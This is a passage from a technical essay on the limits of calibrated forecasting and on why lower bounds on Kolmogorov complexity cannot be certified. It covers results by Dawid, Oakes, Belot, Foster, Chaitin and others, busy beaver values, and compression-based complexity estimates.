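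If the data come from a hypothesis with positive weight in a mixture, the theorem implies that the mixture will be calibrated with probability one. By dominance, any event to which the mixture gives probability zero, including miscalibration, also has probability zero under that hypothesis.

### No forecaster is calibrated on every sequence

Dawid doubted, without ruling it out, that some coherent prior might be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none is. Suppose the probability of a 1 depends on the forecast x. If x is at most 1/2, a 1 occurs with probability x + 1/2, and otherwise with probability 1 − x. The forecast then never equals the true probability. For example, if the forecaster says 0.3 infinitely often, the true probability is 0.8 each time, and ones follow about 80 per cent of those forecasts.

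Nature can do the same without any randomness, as Dawid pointed out in a comment on Oakes's paper. It plays 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Each announced value p then contributes at least n(p)/2 to the calibration error, so after T forecasts the error is at least T/2.

If the forecaster is a program, nature can be one too. As in Putnam's argument, nature's program only has to run the forecaster and choose each outcome using a close estimate of the forecast. Assuming that the world is computable therefore doesn't help a computable forecaster. Legg also cites Vladimir V'yugin's stronger result that an efficient randomised procedure produces, with high probability, sequences that no computable forecasting system predicts.

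*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses the game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to show how common such sequences are. On each turn, the second player follows nature's rule until the average discrepancy is at least 0.25 in absolute value, either on the days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the rest. After 100 days, 300 more are always enough. The forecaster fails to be calibrated however the first player moves, so the sequences on which any given forecaster is calibrated are exceptional in the topological sense. There are only countably many computable forecasters, and Belot shows that all of them are miscalibrated on a typical sequence. No program can print such a sequence, because another program could then predict it with certainty and be perfectly calibrated.

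### Belot's charge and Elga's reply

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" means pride), uses results of this kind to object to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. A Bayesian who has not excluded some biases in advance is practically guaranteed to find a coin's bias from endless tosses. But when the task is to decide whether a sequence of bits, revealed one at a time, is the binary expansion of a fraction, open-minded Bayesians fail on typical sequences. Yet the Bayesian is equally certain of success at both tasks. Belot argues that a theory of rationality should not demand certainty of success where failure is typical.

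A set of sequences can be large, or "typical", in the topological sense and still have probability zero under a familiar measure, such as the one for endless fair coin flips. Dawid relied on measure when he wrote that the sequences that defeat every computable forecaster must be sparse, since every computable Bayesian gives them probability zero. Belot replies by judging size topologically, which makes these sequences typical.

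Adam Elga replied to Belot in *Bayesian Humility* (2016). The theorems that force Bayesians to be certain of success assume countable additivity, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, accept the rule only for finite lists. Elga pointed out that these Bayesians are free to doubt they will reach the truth.

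For example, suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to "zeros forever" and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over the days on which the first 1 might appear, so that each day gets probability zero. The probability of "zeros forever" then stays at 1/2 no matter how many zeros arrive. They therefore give probability 1/2 to a sequence on which they will never become confident of the truth.

Elga's reply shows that Bayesians can avoid Belot's conclusion about convergence, but it helps less with calibration. The bound for 10,000 forecasts involves only finitely many possible outcomes, so it holds without countable additivity, and the forecaster must still be 99 per cent confident of a good record. Dawid thought that his general conclusion would also still hold without countable additivity.

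### How randomising helps

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be calibrated against any opponent, as long as the opponent does not see the random choice in time to react. The steps below follow a simpler method that Foster published in 1999.

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals, and announce only their midpoints.
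2. For each interval, look back at the occasions when the forecaster announced its midpoint. If ones came up more often than the interval's upper end, the interval has a surplus, which is the number of ones minus the upper end times the number of forecasts. If they came up less often than its lower end, it has a shortfall, which is the lower end times the number of forecasts minus the number of ones.
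3. If some interval has neither, announce its midpoint.
4. Otherwise, find an interval with a surplus S directly below an interval with a shortfall D. Announce the lower midpoint with probability D/(S + D) and the upper one with probability S/(S + D).

Step 4 is always possible. The lowest interval can't have a shortfall, because the frequency of ones is never below 0, and the highest can't have a surplus. So, going up from the lowest interval, some interval with a surplus must be followed by one with a shortfall.

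Suppose the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 has a surplus of 2, and the one from 0.5 to 0.6 has a shortfall of 3. The forecaster announces 0.45 with probability 3/5 and 0.55 with probability 2/5. If a 1 follows, the surplus rises to 2.5 if the forecast was 0.45, or the shortfall drops to 2.5 if it was 0.55. If a 0 follows, the surplus drops to 1.5 or the shortfall rises to 3.5, respectively. The sum of the squares of the surplus and shortfall was 4 + 9 = 13, and the expected sum afterwards is 13.25 whether the outcome is 1 or 0.

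In general, the expected sum of squares over all intervals rises by at most 1 per round, so it is at most T after T rounds. The surpluses and shortfalls themselves then add up to at most √(mT) on average. Each midpoint is 1/(2m) from the ends of its interval, which adds at most T/(2m), so

expected calibration error ≤ √(mT) + T/(2m).

With T = 1,000,000 forecasts and m = 100 intervals, the total error is 10,000 + 5,000 = 15,000, or 0.015 per forecast. Choosing m close to the cube root of T gives a total error of about 1.5 × T^(2/3).

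The guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the method, the whole history and the probabilities 3/5 and 2/5, as long as the adversary chooses each outcome without seeing which midpoint was drawn. An adversary who saw the draw would follow 0.45 with a 1 and 0.55 with a 0, and the impossibility result would apply again. The random numbers must therefore be unpredictable to the adversary. A program that draws them from a known seed is deterministic, so an adversary can run a copy of it and compute each forecast in advance. The guarantee also fails if people read the forecast and act on it in ways that change the outcome.

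This method uses only its own record, so it would achieve the same calibration for rain, share prices or coin flips with no knowledge of any of them. A well-calibrated record is therefore not in itself a sign of knowledge.

### How small can the error be?

For more than two decades, the best upper bound was of order T^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, give the first explicit figure, an error of order T^0.662942288. Their proof shows that a forecaster with this error exists but does not give a fast way to run it. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a forecaster that runs in polynomial time, again with an unspecified improvement over the exponent 2/3.

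Fair coin flips give a lower bound on the error of order √T. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised it to T^0.528 in 2021, and Dagan and colleagues raised it to T^0.54389 with an adversary that does not need to see any forecasts, even past ones. For a million forecasts, ignoring constant factors, T^(2/3) is 10,000, the new upper bound is about 9,500 and the best lower bound is about 1,830. The new upper bound improves on T^(2/3) by so little that constant factors could outweigh the gain at realistic values of T. The best possible exponent is unknown.

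The improvements come from a board game played on a line of cells. Each cell stands for a small range of probabilities, and a plus or minus sign in a cell records the direction of an uncorrected error. One player points to an empty cell. The other puts a sign there and may erase any minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, which corresponds to cancelling old errors with new ones. If few signs survive under good play, a forecaster with a small calibration error exists.

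To cancel errors in this way, a forecaster must announce probabilities that differ from its best estimates. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) contrasts this with an "honest" forecaster who knows the true probability each time and rounds it to a grid, which gives a calibration error of order T^(2/3). To get below that rate, a forecaster must deliberately depart from what it believes.

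### Counting nearby forecasts together

The standard calibration error treats 0.5 and 0.5001 as unrelated forecasts. Ji and Gu (2026) point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that this makes the error unstable. If half the outcomes are ones, always forecasting 0.5 gives an error of zero. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast means each one is compared only with its own outcome, and the error jumps to about T/2, where T is the number of forecasts.

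Smooth calibration error avoids this by weighting the discrepancies with a function f of the forecast. The function takes values between −1 and 1, and it may not change by more than the forecast does. The error is the largest total that any such f can produce:

smooth calibration error = the maximum over f of the sum of f(forecast) × (outcome − forecast).

The smooth error gives nearby forecasts nearly the same weight, so a discrepancy at 0.50 can offset one at 0.51. Nature's rule of playing 1 when the forecast is at most 0.5 then causes much less error. Against Laplace's rule of succession, Nature's rule produces the outcomes 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., while the forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. After 1,000 observations, the standard error is about 500, since every 1/2 precedes a 1 and every higher forecast precedes a 0. The smooth error is below 2.4, because the higher forecasts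 approach 1/2.

With this change, a forecaster no longer needs random draws. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that keeps the calibration distance to at most 2√T + 1 for every sequence of T outcomes. Calibration distance is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 forecasts, the bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast.

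Ji and Gu prove that √T is the best possible order, since an adversary can force an expected smooth error of at least (9/155)√T. Fair coin flips don't force this much error, because a forecaster can offset past discrepancies with slightly biased forecasts that add very little error. Their adversary keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts and makes a 1 more likely when the total is positive and less likely when it is negative. To bring the total back toward zero, the forecaster must overestimate when the true probability is above 1/2 and underestimate when it is below 1/2. These errors occur at different forecasts, so they don't cancel. If the total reaches √T/3 in size, the adversary repeats a single outcome until the end so that the total can't shrink.

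### Tests chosen in advance

A forecaster that always predicts 0.5 on an alternating sequence also passes the smooth test. Checking odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately exposes the problem. Multicalibration applies this kind of check to a whole family of groups. A group may depend on the context of a forecast, such as the day's number or a patient's age, and in the general version also on the forecast itself. The multicalibration error is the largest calibration error in any group.

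If there are few groups and they depend only on context, a forecaster can run a separate copy of a calibrated method for each combination of groups. With ten groups, that takes up to 1,024 copies. Other methods handle large families of groups much better, with an error bound of order T^(2/3) × √(log of the number of groups), up to further logarithmic factors. Going from a thousand groups to a million raises this bound by about 40 per cent.

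*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that T^(2/3) cannot be improved here, even with three groups. In its example, the context reveals the true probability of each outcome, and the groups are forecasts well above that probability, well below it and close to it. A forecaster who misreports the probability to cancel earlier errors accumulates error in one of the first two groups, while one who doesn't accumulates random errors in the third. The strategies that beat T^(2/3) for ordinary calibration therefore fail when error is also measured within these groups.

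Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced a related standard, outcome indistinguishability, in 2021. It compares the real outcomes with simulated ones drawn from the forecaster's probabilities. The forecasts meet the standard if no test in a chosen family can distinguish the two by more than a small margin.

These guarantees all depend on fixing the family of tests. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, considered a much stricter criterion that uses every computable rule for choosing days, and proved that any two computable forecasters who meet it must eventually agree. Suppose one such forecaster were higher than the other by more than 0.01 on infinitely many days. A program could pick out those days. On them, both average forecasts would have to approach the frequency of the event, but they couldn't, because they would always differ by more than 0.01.

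If a program prints a sequence, its forecasts of 0 and 1 for that sequence meet the criterion. Any other computable forecaster that meets the criterion on that sequence must therefore assign the right answers probabilities that approach 1, and Putnam's argument shows that no program can do this on every computable sequence. Logical induction, a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, likewise has to pass only a limited set of tests.

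### What the universal prior guarantees

Solomonoff's normalised universal prior does better, but it is uncomputable. It is a true measure, so Dawid's theorem applies to it. It also dominates every computable measure, so if a computable measure generates the data, the prior is calibrated with probability one under every rule for choosing days.

A guarantee "with probability one" still allows exceptions, such as endless zeros from a fair coin. For some universal priors, the exceptions also include sequences that are random by Per Martin-Löf's definition. A sequence is random in this sense for a measure μ if it passes every statistical test of a kind that a program can carry out, and data from μ have this property with probability one. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) constructs a universal prior M and a random sequence on which M's predictions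 do not converge to μ's. Dominance still applies on that sequence, so M's total log loss exceeds μ's by no more than a fixed amount.

Hutter and Muchnik left open whether other universal priors converge on every random sequence. They built a lower semicomputable mixture that converges on every random sequence of every computable measure, but the mixture is not universal because it includes only measures and functions close to measures.

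Rare events cause a different problem, because even when the difference between M's probability and the true one tends to zero, the ratio between them can grow without limit. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the probability of a 1 on day n is 1/(2n³), which leaves a 45 per cent chance that no 1 ever appears. After a long run of zeros, M's probability for a 1 is too high by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. Both probabilities are tiny, so the error barely affects log loss or average calibration, but it matters to anyone deciding how much to pay for insurance against the event.

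### Probabilities of hypotheses

Calibration can only be checked against outcomes. A prediction about the next observation can always be checked once that observation arrives, but no observation will settle whether a coin is fair, because every finite sequence of flips is compatible with a fair coin. Some hypotheses even make identical predictions. In one of Belot's examples, a coin has a bias of two-thirds towards either heads or tails, and it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses eventually reveal the bias but never the kind of coin.

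A good calibration record on observations does not justify the probabilities a system assigns to its hypotheses. After 1, 1, 1, the three-hypothesis mixture gave "all ones" a posterior of 16/17. Adding the mixture to its own list of hypotheses reduced that posterior to 8/17 without changing any forecast. Both versions will always have the same calibration record, so that record cannot be evidence for one posterior over the other.

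Indirect checks are still possible, because a bad predictive record counts against the whole model, including its posteriors. Dawid's example is a forecaster who assumes that days are independent. The forecasts may look calibrated overall, but the assumption is wrong if 1s are more common on days that follow a 1.

Refuted hypotheses can show that a system was overconfident, but they cannot confirm that it was calibrated. Suppose a system has given a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 unrelated hypotheses, and later data contradict 30 of them. At most 70 can be true, so the system was overconfident. If the data contradict only five, the other 95 may still be false in ways that have not yet shown up.

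Simulation can catch errors in how the system computes the posterior. A program picks a hypothesis at random according to the prior weights, generates data from it, and passes only the data to the system. Among simulated cases that begin 1, 1, 1, about 16 in 17 should come from "all ones". This test doesn't check the prior, so the version that reports 8/17 would also pass if the simulation used that version's weights.

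Someone may also know the answer from another source, such as the coin's manufacturer. Researchers measure the calibration of language models this way, using questions with known answers. Applying the result to hypotheses that nobody can settle assumes that the system is as well calibrated on them as on the test questions.

A system can make one guarantee about hypotheses without a record. If a hypothesis with prior weight w is true, the chance that its posterior ever falls to w/20 or below is at most 1 in 20. This is because, under the true hypothesis, the ratio of the mixture's probability for the data to the hypothesis's own probability behaves like a gambler's stake in a fair game. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. In the three-hypothesis mixture, "fair coin" has a weight of 1/4. If the coin is fair, its posterior falls to 1/80 or below only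 if the flips begin with six ones or with seven alternating digits starting with 1. These two openings have a combined probability of 3/128, or about 2.3 per cent. A system can therefore limit the chance that it will nearly dismiss a particular true hypothesis, even though it can't show that its posteriors are calibrated.

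## Can a system certify that a hypothesis is simple or complex?

Checkable evidence can show that a system's figure for the complexity of a hypothesis is too high, but not that it is too low. A 400-bit program that prints x and halts, together with the number of steps it takes, certifies that K(x) is at most 400. Anyone can run the program for that many steps and compare its output with x. K(x) is more than 400 only if no program of up to 400 bits prints x. Running all of those programs doesn't establish this, because some may never halt.

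The text of a program or a table of probabilities is a finite string, so the results for strings come first. A further problem arises when many different programs compute the same hypothesis.

### Berry's paradox

The phrase "the smallest number that cannot be named in fewer than twenty words" names that number in twelve words. Bertrand Russell credited this paradox to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. If we replace naming a number with writing a program that prints it, the paradox becomes a proof that no program computes K.

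Suppose some program computes the complexity K of any string. We can then write a second program that goes through all strings in order of length, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds n. Such a string exists because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. Say the fixed part of this second program, including the routine for K, takes 10,000 bits, and let n be 11,000. Writing n takes 30 bits if we double each of its 14 binary digits and add a two-bit end marker. The whole program is therefore 10,030 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print. If the fixed part is longer, we can reach the same contradiction by choosing a larger n, since writing n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits.

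According to Vitányi's *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020), Kolmogorov stated the result without proof in 1965, and Alexander Zvonkin and Leonid Levin may have published the first written proof in 1970.

A program could instead report the complexity of some strings and run forever on the rest. Vitányi proves that if its answers are always correct, such a program can answer for only finitely many strings, so a finite table could replace it. If it answered for infinitely many, we could run it on all strings in parallel and print the first one whose reported complexity exceeds n. Such a string would eventually turn up, since only finitely many strings have complexity n or less, and this would lead to the same contradiction as before. Vitányi's theorem is about plain complexity, which allows one program to be the beginning of another, but the argument also works for K.

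In the worst case, knowing a string hardly reduces the information needed to specify its complexity. The complexity of an n-bit string is a number at most slightly larger than n, so about log₂ n bits are enough to write it down. For every n, there are n-bit strings x for which a program given x must still be at least log₂ n bits long, less a constant, to output the complexity of x. For such a million-bit string, the minimum is about 20 bits, less the constant. Vitányi attributes most of this additional information to the halting problem.

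### How far off is the search from above?

The search described in the first section records the shortest program found so far that prints x. If x is two million zeros, a search limited to a million steps cannot find any program that prints it, because printing x takes more than a million steps. The search then gives only the trivial upper bound of about two million bits, although a very short loop can print x.

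A longer search fixes this example, but no computable rule for setting the time limit keeps the error bounded. If the recorded length were always within 50 bits of K, subtracting 50 would give a computable lower bound that is correct for every string and grows without limit. The program from Berry's paradox could then search for a string whose lower bound exceeds n, which leads to a contradiction. The same argument works for any fixed number in place of 50, so under any such rule, some strings have recorded lengths that are too high by more than that number.

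A system can at least narrow down the candidates. Vitányi describes fast methods, found by Bruno Bauwens, Jason Teutsch and others, that turn x into a list guaranteed to contain a program for x within a constant number of bits of the shortest. To guarantee that accuracy, the size of the list must grow at least with the square of the length of x. The system also can't tell which entry is that program, because a shorter entry that might produce x may still be running.

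### Chaitin's theorem

Mathematical proof can sometimes establish what running a program cannot, such as that the program is caught in a loop and will never print anything. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that proof is of little help with lower bounds on complexity. For every sound formal theory T whose proofs a program can check, there is a number L such that T does not prove "K(x) exceeds L" for any string x, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

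The proof uses a program that searches T's proofs for one that ends in "K(x) exceeds L" for some x, then prints that x and halts. If the proof checker and the search routine take 10,000 bits and writing L = 10,030 takes another 30, the program is L bits long. If the search succeeded, this program would print x, so K(x) would be at most L and T would have proved a falsehood. T is sound, so the search never succeeds.

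Unlike Legg's theorem about strong predictors, Chaitin's assumes only a consistent theory that can verify finite computations. If such a theory proved a false statement "K(x) exceeds L", some program of at most L bits would print x. The theory could also prove this by verifying the program's run step by step, so it would be inconsistent.

*Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) carries out the argument in Agda, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof. The paper treats each program as a whole number, so a statement about all programs up to some length becomes a statement about a finite range of numbers.

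Chaitin's argument requires only that a program can check the evidence for a claim and that false claims never have such evidence. The limit therefore applies to every system of certificates for lower bounds on complexity, including those that don't use mathematical proofs. *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories* (2026) notes that the share of strings that are incompressible, up to a logarithmic term, tends to one as their length grows. But any given system can certify this for only finitely many strings.

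### Does the constant measure a theory's information?

In this proof, the length of the proof checker mostly determines L. Chaitin compared the limit to weight, saying that ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem. Other writers treated L as a measure of a theory's information content or power. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen rejected this reading in his 1998 paper *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*. He argued that how programs are coded determines L, so L does not reflect the theory's power.

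Two unusual universal machines illustrate the objection. The first does nothing unless its input begins with a million zeros and a one. If it does, the machine runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of the input. Every string therefore has a complexity of more than a million bits on this machine, and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove this from the machine's definition.

If an input begins with 1, the other machine drops the 1 and runs the rest on an ordinary universal machine. The one-bit program 0 searches T's proofs for a proof that program 0 does not print some particular string x, and prints x if it finds one. If T is sound, no such proof exists, so program 0 runs forever. Every string therefore has a complexity above 1 on this machine, but T can't prove this for any string. If T is standard set theory, the same holds for every weaker theory, so set theory and elementary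 arithmetic share a constant of 1.

One reply is that everyone should first agree on an ordinary machine. Adding theorems to a theory then never lowers its constant, but the constant is still a poor measure of the theory's power. If we add one true axiom to elementary arithmetic, "K(x) exceeds 1,000,000" for some patternless string x, the constant becomes at least a million. Set theory proves far more mathematics than this extended arithmetic, yet its constant on an ordinary machine is probably only some thousands of bits, as the next examples suggest.

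Adding a long axiom does not by itself raise a theory's constant. The previous example may appeal to defenders of the information reading, because its new axiom contains x and is therefore more than a million bits long. But we could instead add to arithmetic a long, patternless selection of set theory's theorems about numbers, none of which arithmetic can prove from the others. The resulting theory might take a million bits to describe, yet its constant cannot exceed set theory's. A theory's constant can exceed the length of its shortest description by at most a small correction, and it may be far lower.

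### Busy Beavers

If a theory could settle whether each program of up to L bits halts, it could prove "K(x) exceeds L" for any x that none of those programs prints. Research on the busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, gives an idea of how large L can be.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules with one row for each internal state. Radó asked for S(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. Anyone who knows S(n) can run every n-state machine for that many steps and conclude that those still running will never halt. The usual way to find S(n), according to Quanta Magazine (2025), is to simulate all the machines and look for signs, such as repeating loops, that some will never halt.

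Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the first new Busy Beaver value in more than 40 years. Their proof, which the proof assistant Coq has checked, determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) records that volunteers, one of them using the AI model Claude, finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, on 25 July 2026.

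At this small scale, we can certify lower bounds on complexity. We can run every five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps and list what the halting ones leave on the tape. Any string not on the list provably needs at least six states. A five-state machine's table has ten entries with 21 possibilities each, so 44 bits are enough to identify the machine. Nobody can yet compile the full list for six states, because 1,064 machines remained unresolved at the end of July 2026, counting equivalent ones once.

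Busy beaver values grow faster than any computable function of machine size. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) uses a version defined directly by complexity, in which B(k) is the largest number n with K(n) at most k. This version is closely related to running times. If we had a time limit long enough for every halting k-bit program to finish, we could find a string of complexity above k. The time limit itself must therefore have a complexity of nearly k, so no short formula can describe it.

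Somewhere above five states, standard set theory can no longer determine S(n). Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine to show this for 7,910 states, relying on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the record as 215 states, which Vladimir Reshetnikov reached on 21 October 2026 with a proof that Claude helped to formalise. The machine behind this bound goes through every proof in set theory and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts, but set theory can't prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. The true threshold may be much lower, and Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, asks whether set theory already fails to determine S(20).

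A 215-state machine has 430 table entries with 861 possibilities each, so about 4,200 bits are enough to identify it, compared with about 236,000 for the 7,910-state machine. Chaitin's search program does much the same work as the 215-state machine, but it would need more states because it also has to recognise statements about complexity and print a string. On a universal machine that accepts such tables as programs, set theory's constant is therefore more likely to be in the thousands of bits than in the millions. Set theory cannot prove that any file, even one of several gigabytes, has a complexity above that constant.

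### Trusting the source

Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. If we toss a fair coin a million times, we can therefore be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the resulting string has a complexity of at least 999,990 bits. Elementary arithmetic can prove this bound on the proportion of strings, because it follows from counting the short programs. But if the constant for elementary arithmetic is in the thousands, elementary arithmetic cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity this high.

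The argument also works for sources other than fair coins. Suppose a hypothesis P generates a string x of some fixed length. Then

probability that K(x) < −log₂ P(x) − k is at most 2^(−k).

If the complexity K(x) of a string x is more than k bits below −log₂ P(x), then P(x) is less than 2^(−K(x)) × 2^(−k). The numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most one, so the total probability of all such strings is below 2^(−k). For example, suppose a coin that comes up 1 nine times in ten gives 900 ones in 1,000 tosses. For that sequence, −log₂ P(x) is 469. Before the tosses, the chance of getting a sequence whose complexity is more than ten bits below its −log₂ P(x) was less than one in 1,024, so we can be confident that this one has a complexity of at least 459. Vitányi cites work by Peter Bloem and colleagues that extends the idea to sources known only to belong to a given class. The chance that their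 computable estimate of the complexity is off by more than k bits shrinks exponentially with k.

This confidence depends on how the string arose. Someone who receives only the string can't check its origin, because a short program with a 128-bit seed can print a million digits that pass every practical test of randomness. We also have to fix the universal machine before the tosses, because afterwards someone could design a machine with a one-bit program for the string that came up. Selection also lowers our confidence. If someone produces 1,000 strings by independent coin tosses and picks the most compressible, the chance that it is compressible by more than ten bits could be as high as 62 per cent. Most hypotheses aren't drawn at random either. Usually a person or a program searched for them, often with a preference for simple ones.

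### Many programs, one hypothesis

Many programs can compute the same hypothesis, and its complexity is the length of the shortest one. Any program known to compute the hypothesis still gives an upper bound. To improve the bound, we need a shorter program and a reason to believe that it gives the same probabilities for every sequence. No finite number of runs can confirm that it does, although one run was enough to confirm a shorter program for a string.

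As a result, the earlier search no longer works. For any program r, consider the hypothesis that each observation is a fair coin toss, except that observation t is certain to be a 1 if r halts at exactly step t. We can compute this hypothesis by running r for t steps before forecasting observation t. If r never halts, the hypothesis is "fair coin". Let c be the complexity of "fair coin".

Suppose a method could take a program for any hypothesis and produce estimates that fall to the hypothesis's complexity. Only finitely many hypotheses have complexity c or less, so there is a number T such that every r that halts after step T yields a hypothesis with complexity above c. To find out whether r halts, we could run it for T steps and, if it was still running, continue while watching the estimates for its hypothesis. Either r would halt, or the estimates would reach c, which would show that r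 never halts. This would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

A shorter program with a proof that it computes the same hypothesis is still a valid certificate, but a long enough search is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest program. We can restore that guarantee by measuring the complexity of a particular program's text, or of its position in a fixed list, instead of the complexity of the hypothesis it computes. Two programs that always make the same forecasts may then have different complexities.

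One possible way around the difficulty is to consider finite horizons. For a hypothesis that predicts a single sequence with certainty, we can measure the length of the shortest program that prints the first n observations when given n. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) reports that if this length stays below some fixed bound for all n, the sequence is computable. However, this result does not by itself limit the length of a single program for the whole sequence.

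Vereshchagin (2019), in *Descriptive Complexity of Computable Sequences Revisited*, restates a theorem from his earlier work with Bruno Durand and Alexander Shen that no computable function of the finite-horizon bound limits the complexity of the whole sequence. The proof uses a construction in the style of Putnam's adversary, where the rivals could be, for example, all programs of up to a million bits.

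1. Write one zero per step, and run all the rivals at the same time. Call the first position the test position.
2. If a rival outputs the same digit at the test position as the one written there, flip the written digit and strike that rival off the list.
3. Make the next unwritten position the new test position, and carry on.

Later steps never change an earlier test position, so a rival struck off the list stays wrong. There are finitely many rivals, so the flips eventually stop. Every rival still on the list then either gives a different digit at the last test position or gives none. The finished sequence is computable, because it is all zeros from some point on, but no program of a million bits or fewer computes it.

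Yet every finite beginning of the sequence is simple. The first n digits can change at most once after they have all been written, because any later test position lies beyond them. A program given n can therefore rerun the construction and use one extra bit to choose between the two versions. For the first million digits, the program's length is a modest constant plus the few bits that specify "a million", and the same holds for any other number with a short description.

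Vereshchagin also proves that the gap disappears for programs that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. In the construction, the long program uses its extra length to record which flips took place. A system may therefore show that a hypothesis's forecasts have a short description at every horizon without showing that the hypothesis has a short program.

### A claimed way round Chaitin's limit

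Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures a system by the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by the length of its description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to shorten the description of the other. Proving independence requires lower bounds on complexity, which Choi acknowledges cannot be proved in general because of Chaitin's theorem. Choi proposes a "structural bypass" for systems that apply one short rule repeatedly to inputs of growing size. Most inputs of n bits are nearly incompressible. Choi reasons that a rule of fixed length can't compress them much, so the outputs must also have high complexity, and outputs from unrelated inputs must be independent.

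That step is wrong as stated. A short rule can't add much complexity to its input, but it can remove any amount. The rule "discard the input and print 0" has a very short description, and all its outputs are identical. For the same reason, Choi is wrong to claim that having a short rule is equivalent to producing ever more independent outputs.

The argument holds if we add the condition that at most 2^j inputs of a given size lead to the same output. A fixed search program can then recover the input from the output and j more bits, so the output's complexity is at least the input's, minus j and a small correction. Choi's main example, multiplication, meets this condition. Two factors below a billion together contain up to about 60 bits. Their product is below 10^18, and no number below 10^18 has more than 103,680 divisors, so at most 17 bits are lost. As the factors grow, the share of bits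 lost tends to zero.

The repaired lemma describes typical inputs, so it still does not get around Chaitin's theorem. It relies on the same count of short programs as the coin-toss bound, which the theorem does not rule out. One can prove that most pairs of large products are nearly independent. Doing so for a particular pair requires proving a lower bound on the complexity of one product given the other, and Chaitin's argument limits such bounds to a constant, however many digits the products have.

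## What can practical estimates of complexity support?

Anyone can check an upper bound on complexity by running a program, but Chaitin's theorem limits the lower bounds that any system of certificates can establish. Scientists still estimate the complexity of DNA, images and neural networks. Most of their estimates are at best upper bounds, and the rest depend on an assumption about how the data arose. An upper bound is enough to guarantee that a learned rule will work on new data, but not to show that the rule is the simplest one that fits.

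### File compressors

A compressor such as gzip turns a file into a shorter one, from which a decompressor recovers the original exactly. The decompressor and the compressed file together make a program that prints the original x, so

K(x) ≤ length of the compressed file + length of the decompressor + a few dozen bits to mark where the parts end.

If a file of one million bytes compresses to 300,000 bytes and the decompressor takes up 50,000, the file's complexity is at most about 2.8 million bits. The bound has to include the decompressor's size, because someone could write a decompressor that contains the whole file and prints it on receiving a single bit. We can leave out the decompressor's size when we only rank files under one compressor, since it adds the same amount to each file's total.

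Gzip and other Lempel-Ziv compressors replace a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence. They need about 3.32 million bits to encode the first million decimal digits of π, although a program of a few thousand bits can print them.

Vitányi accepts that nobody can tell how close a compressed length is to K. In their work on clustering data, he and Rudi Cilibrasi assumed that natural data contain no constructs like π and that a good compressor finds most of the regularities, so that K is not much smaller than the compressed length. Hector Zenil, who helped develop a rival method, argues in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) that this assumption discards the regularities that distinguish Kolmogorov complexity from simpler statistical measures. His example is an online encyclopedia of some 332,000 integer sequences, most of which follow a rule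 but contain few repeated segments. The assumption may well hold for many photographs or genomes, but it amounts to an unproved lower bound on K, and a compressed length is not evidence for that bound.

The normalised compression distance, which Grünwald and Vitányi describe as a practical tool for comparing data, relies on the same assumption. For two files x and y, the distance is C(xy) minus the smaller of C(x) and C(y), divided by the larger of the two, where C is compressed length and xy is the two files joined together. If the compressed lengths are 100 and 120 separately and 130 together, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. Compressed lengths are upper bounds on complexity, and subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound in either direction, so users have to judge the distance by how well it sorts cases they already understand.

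### Counting what small machines print

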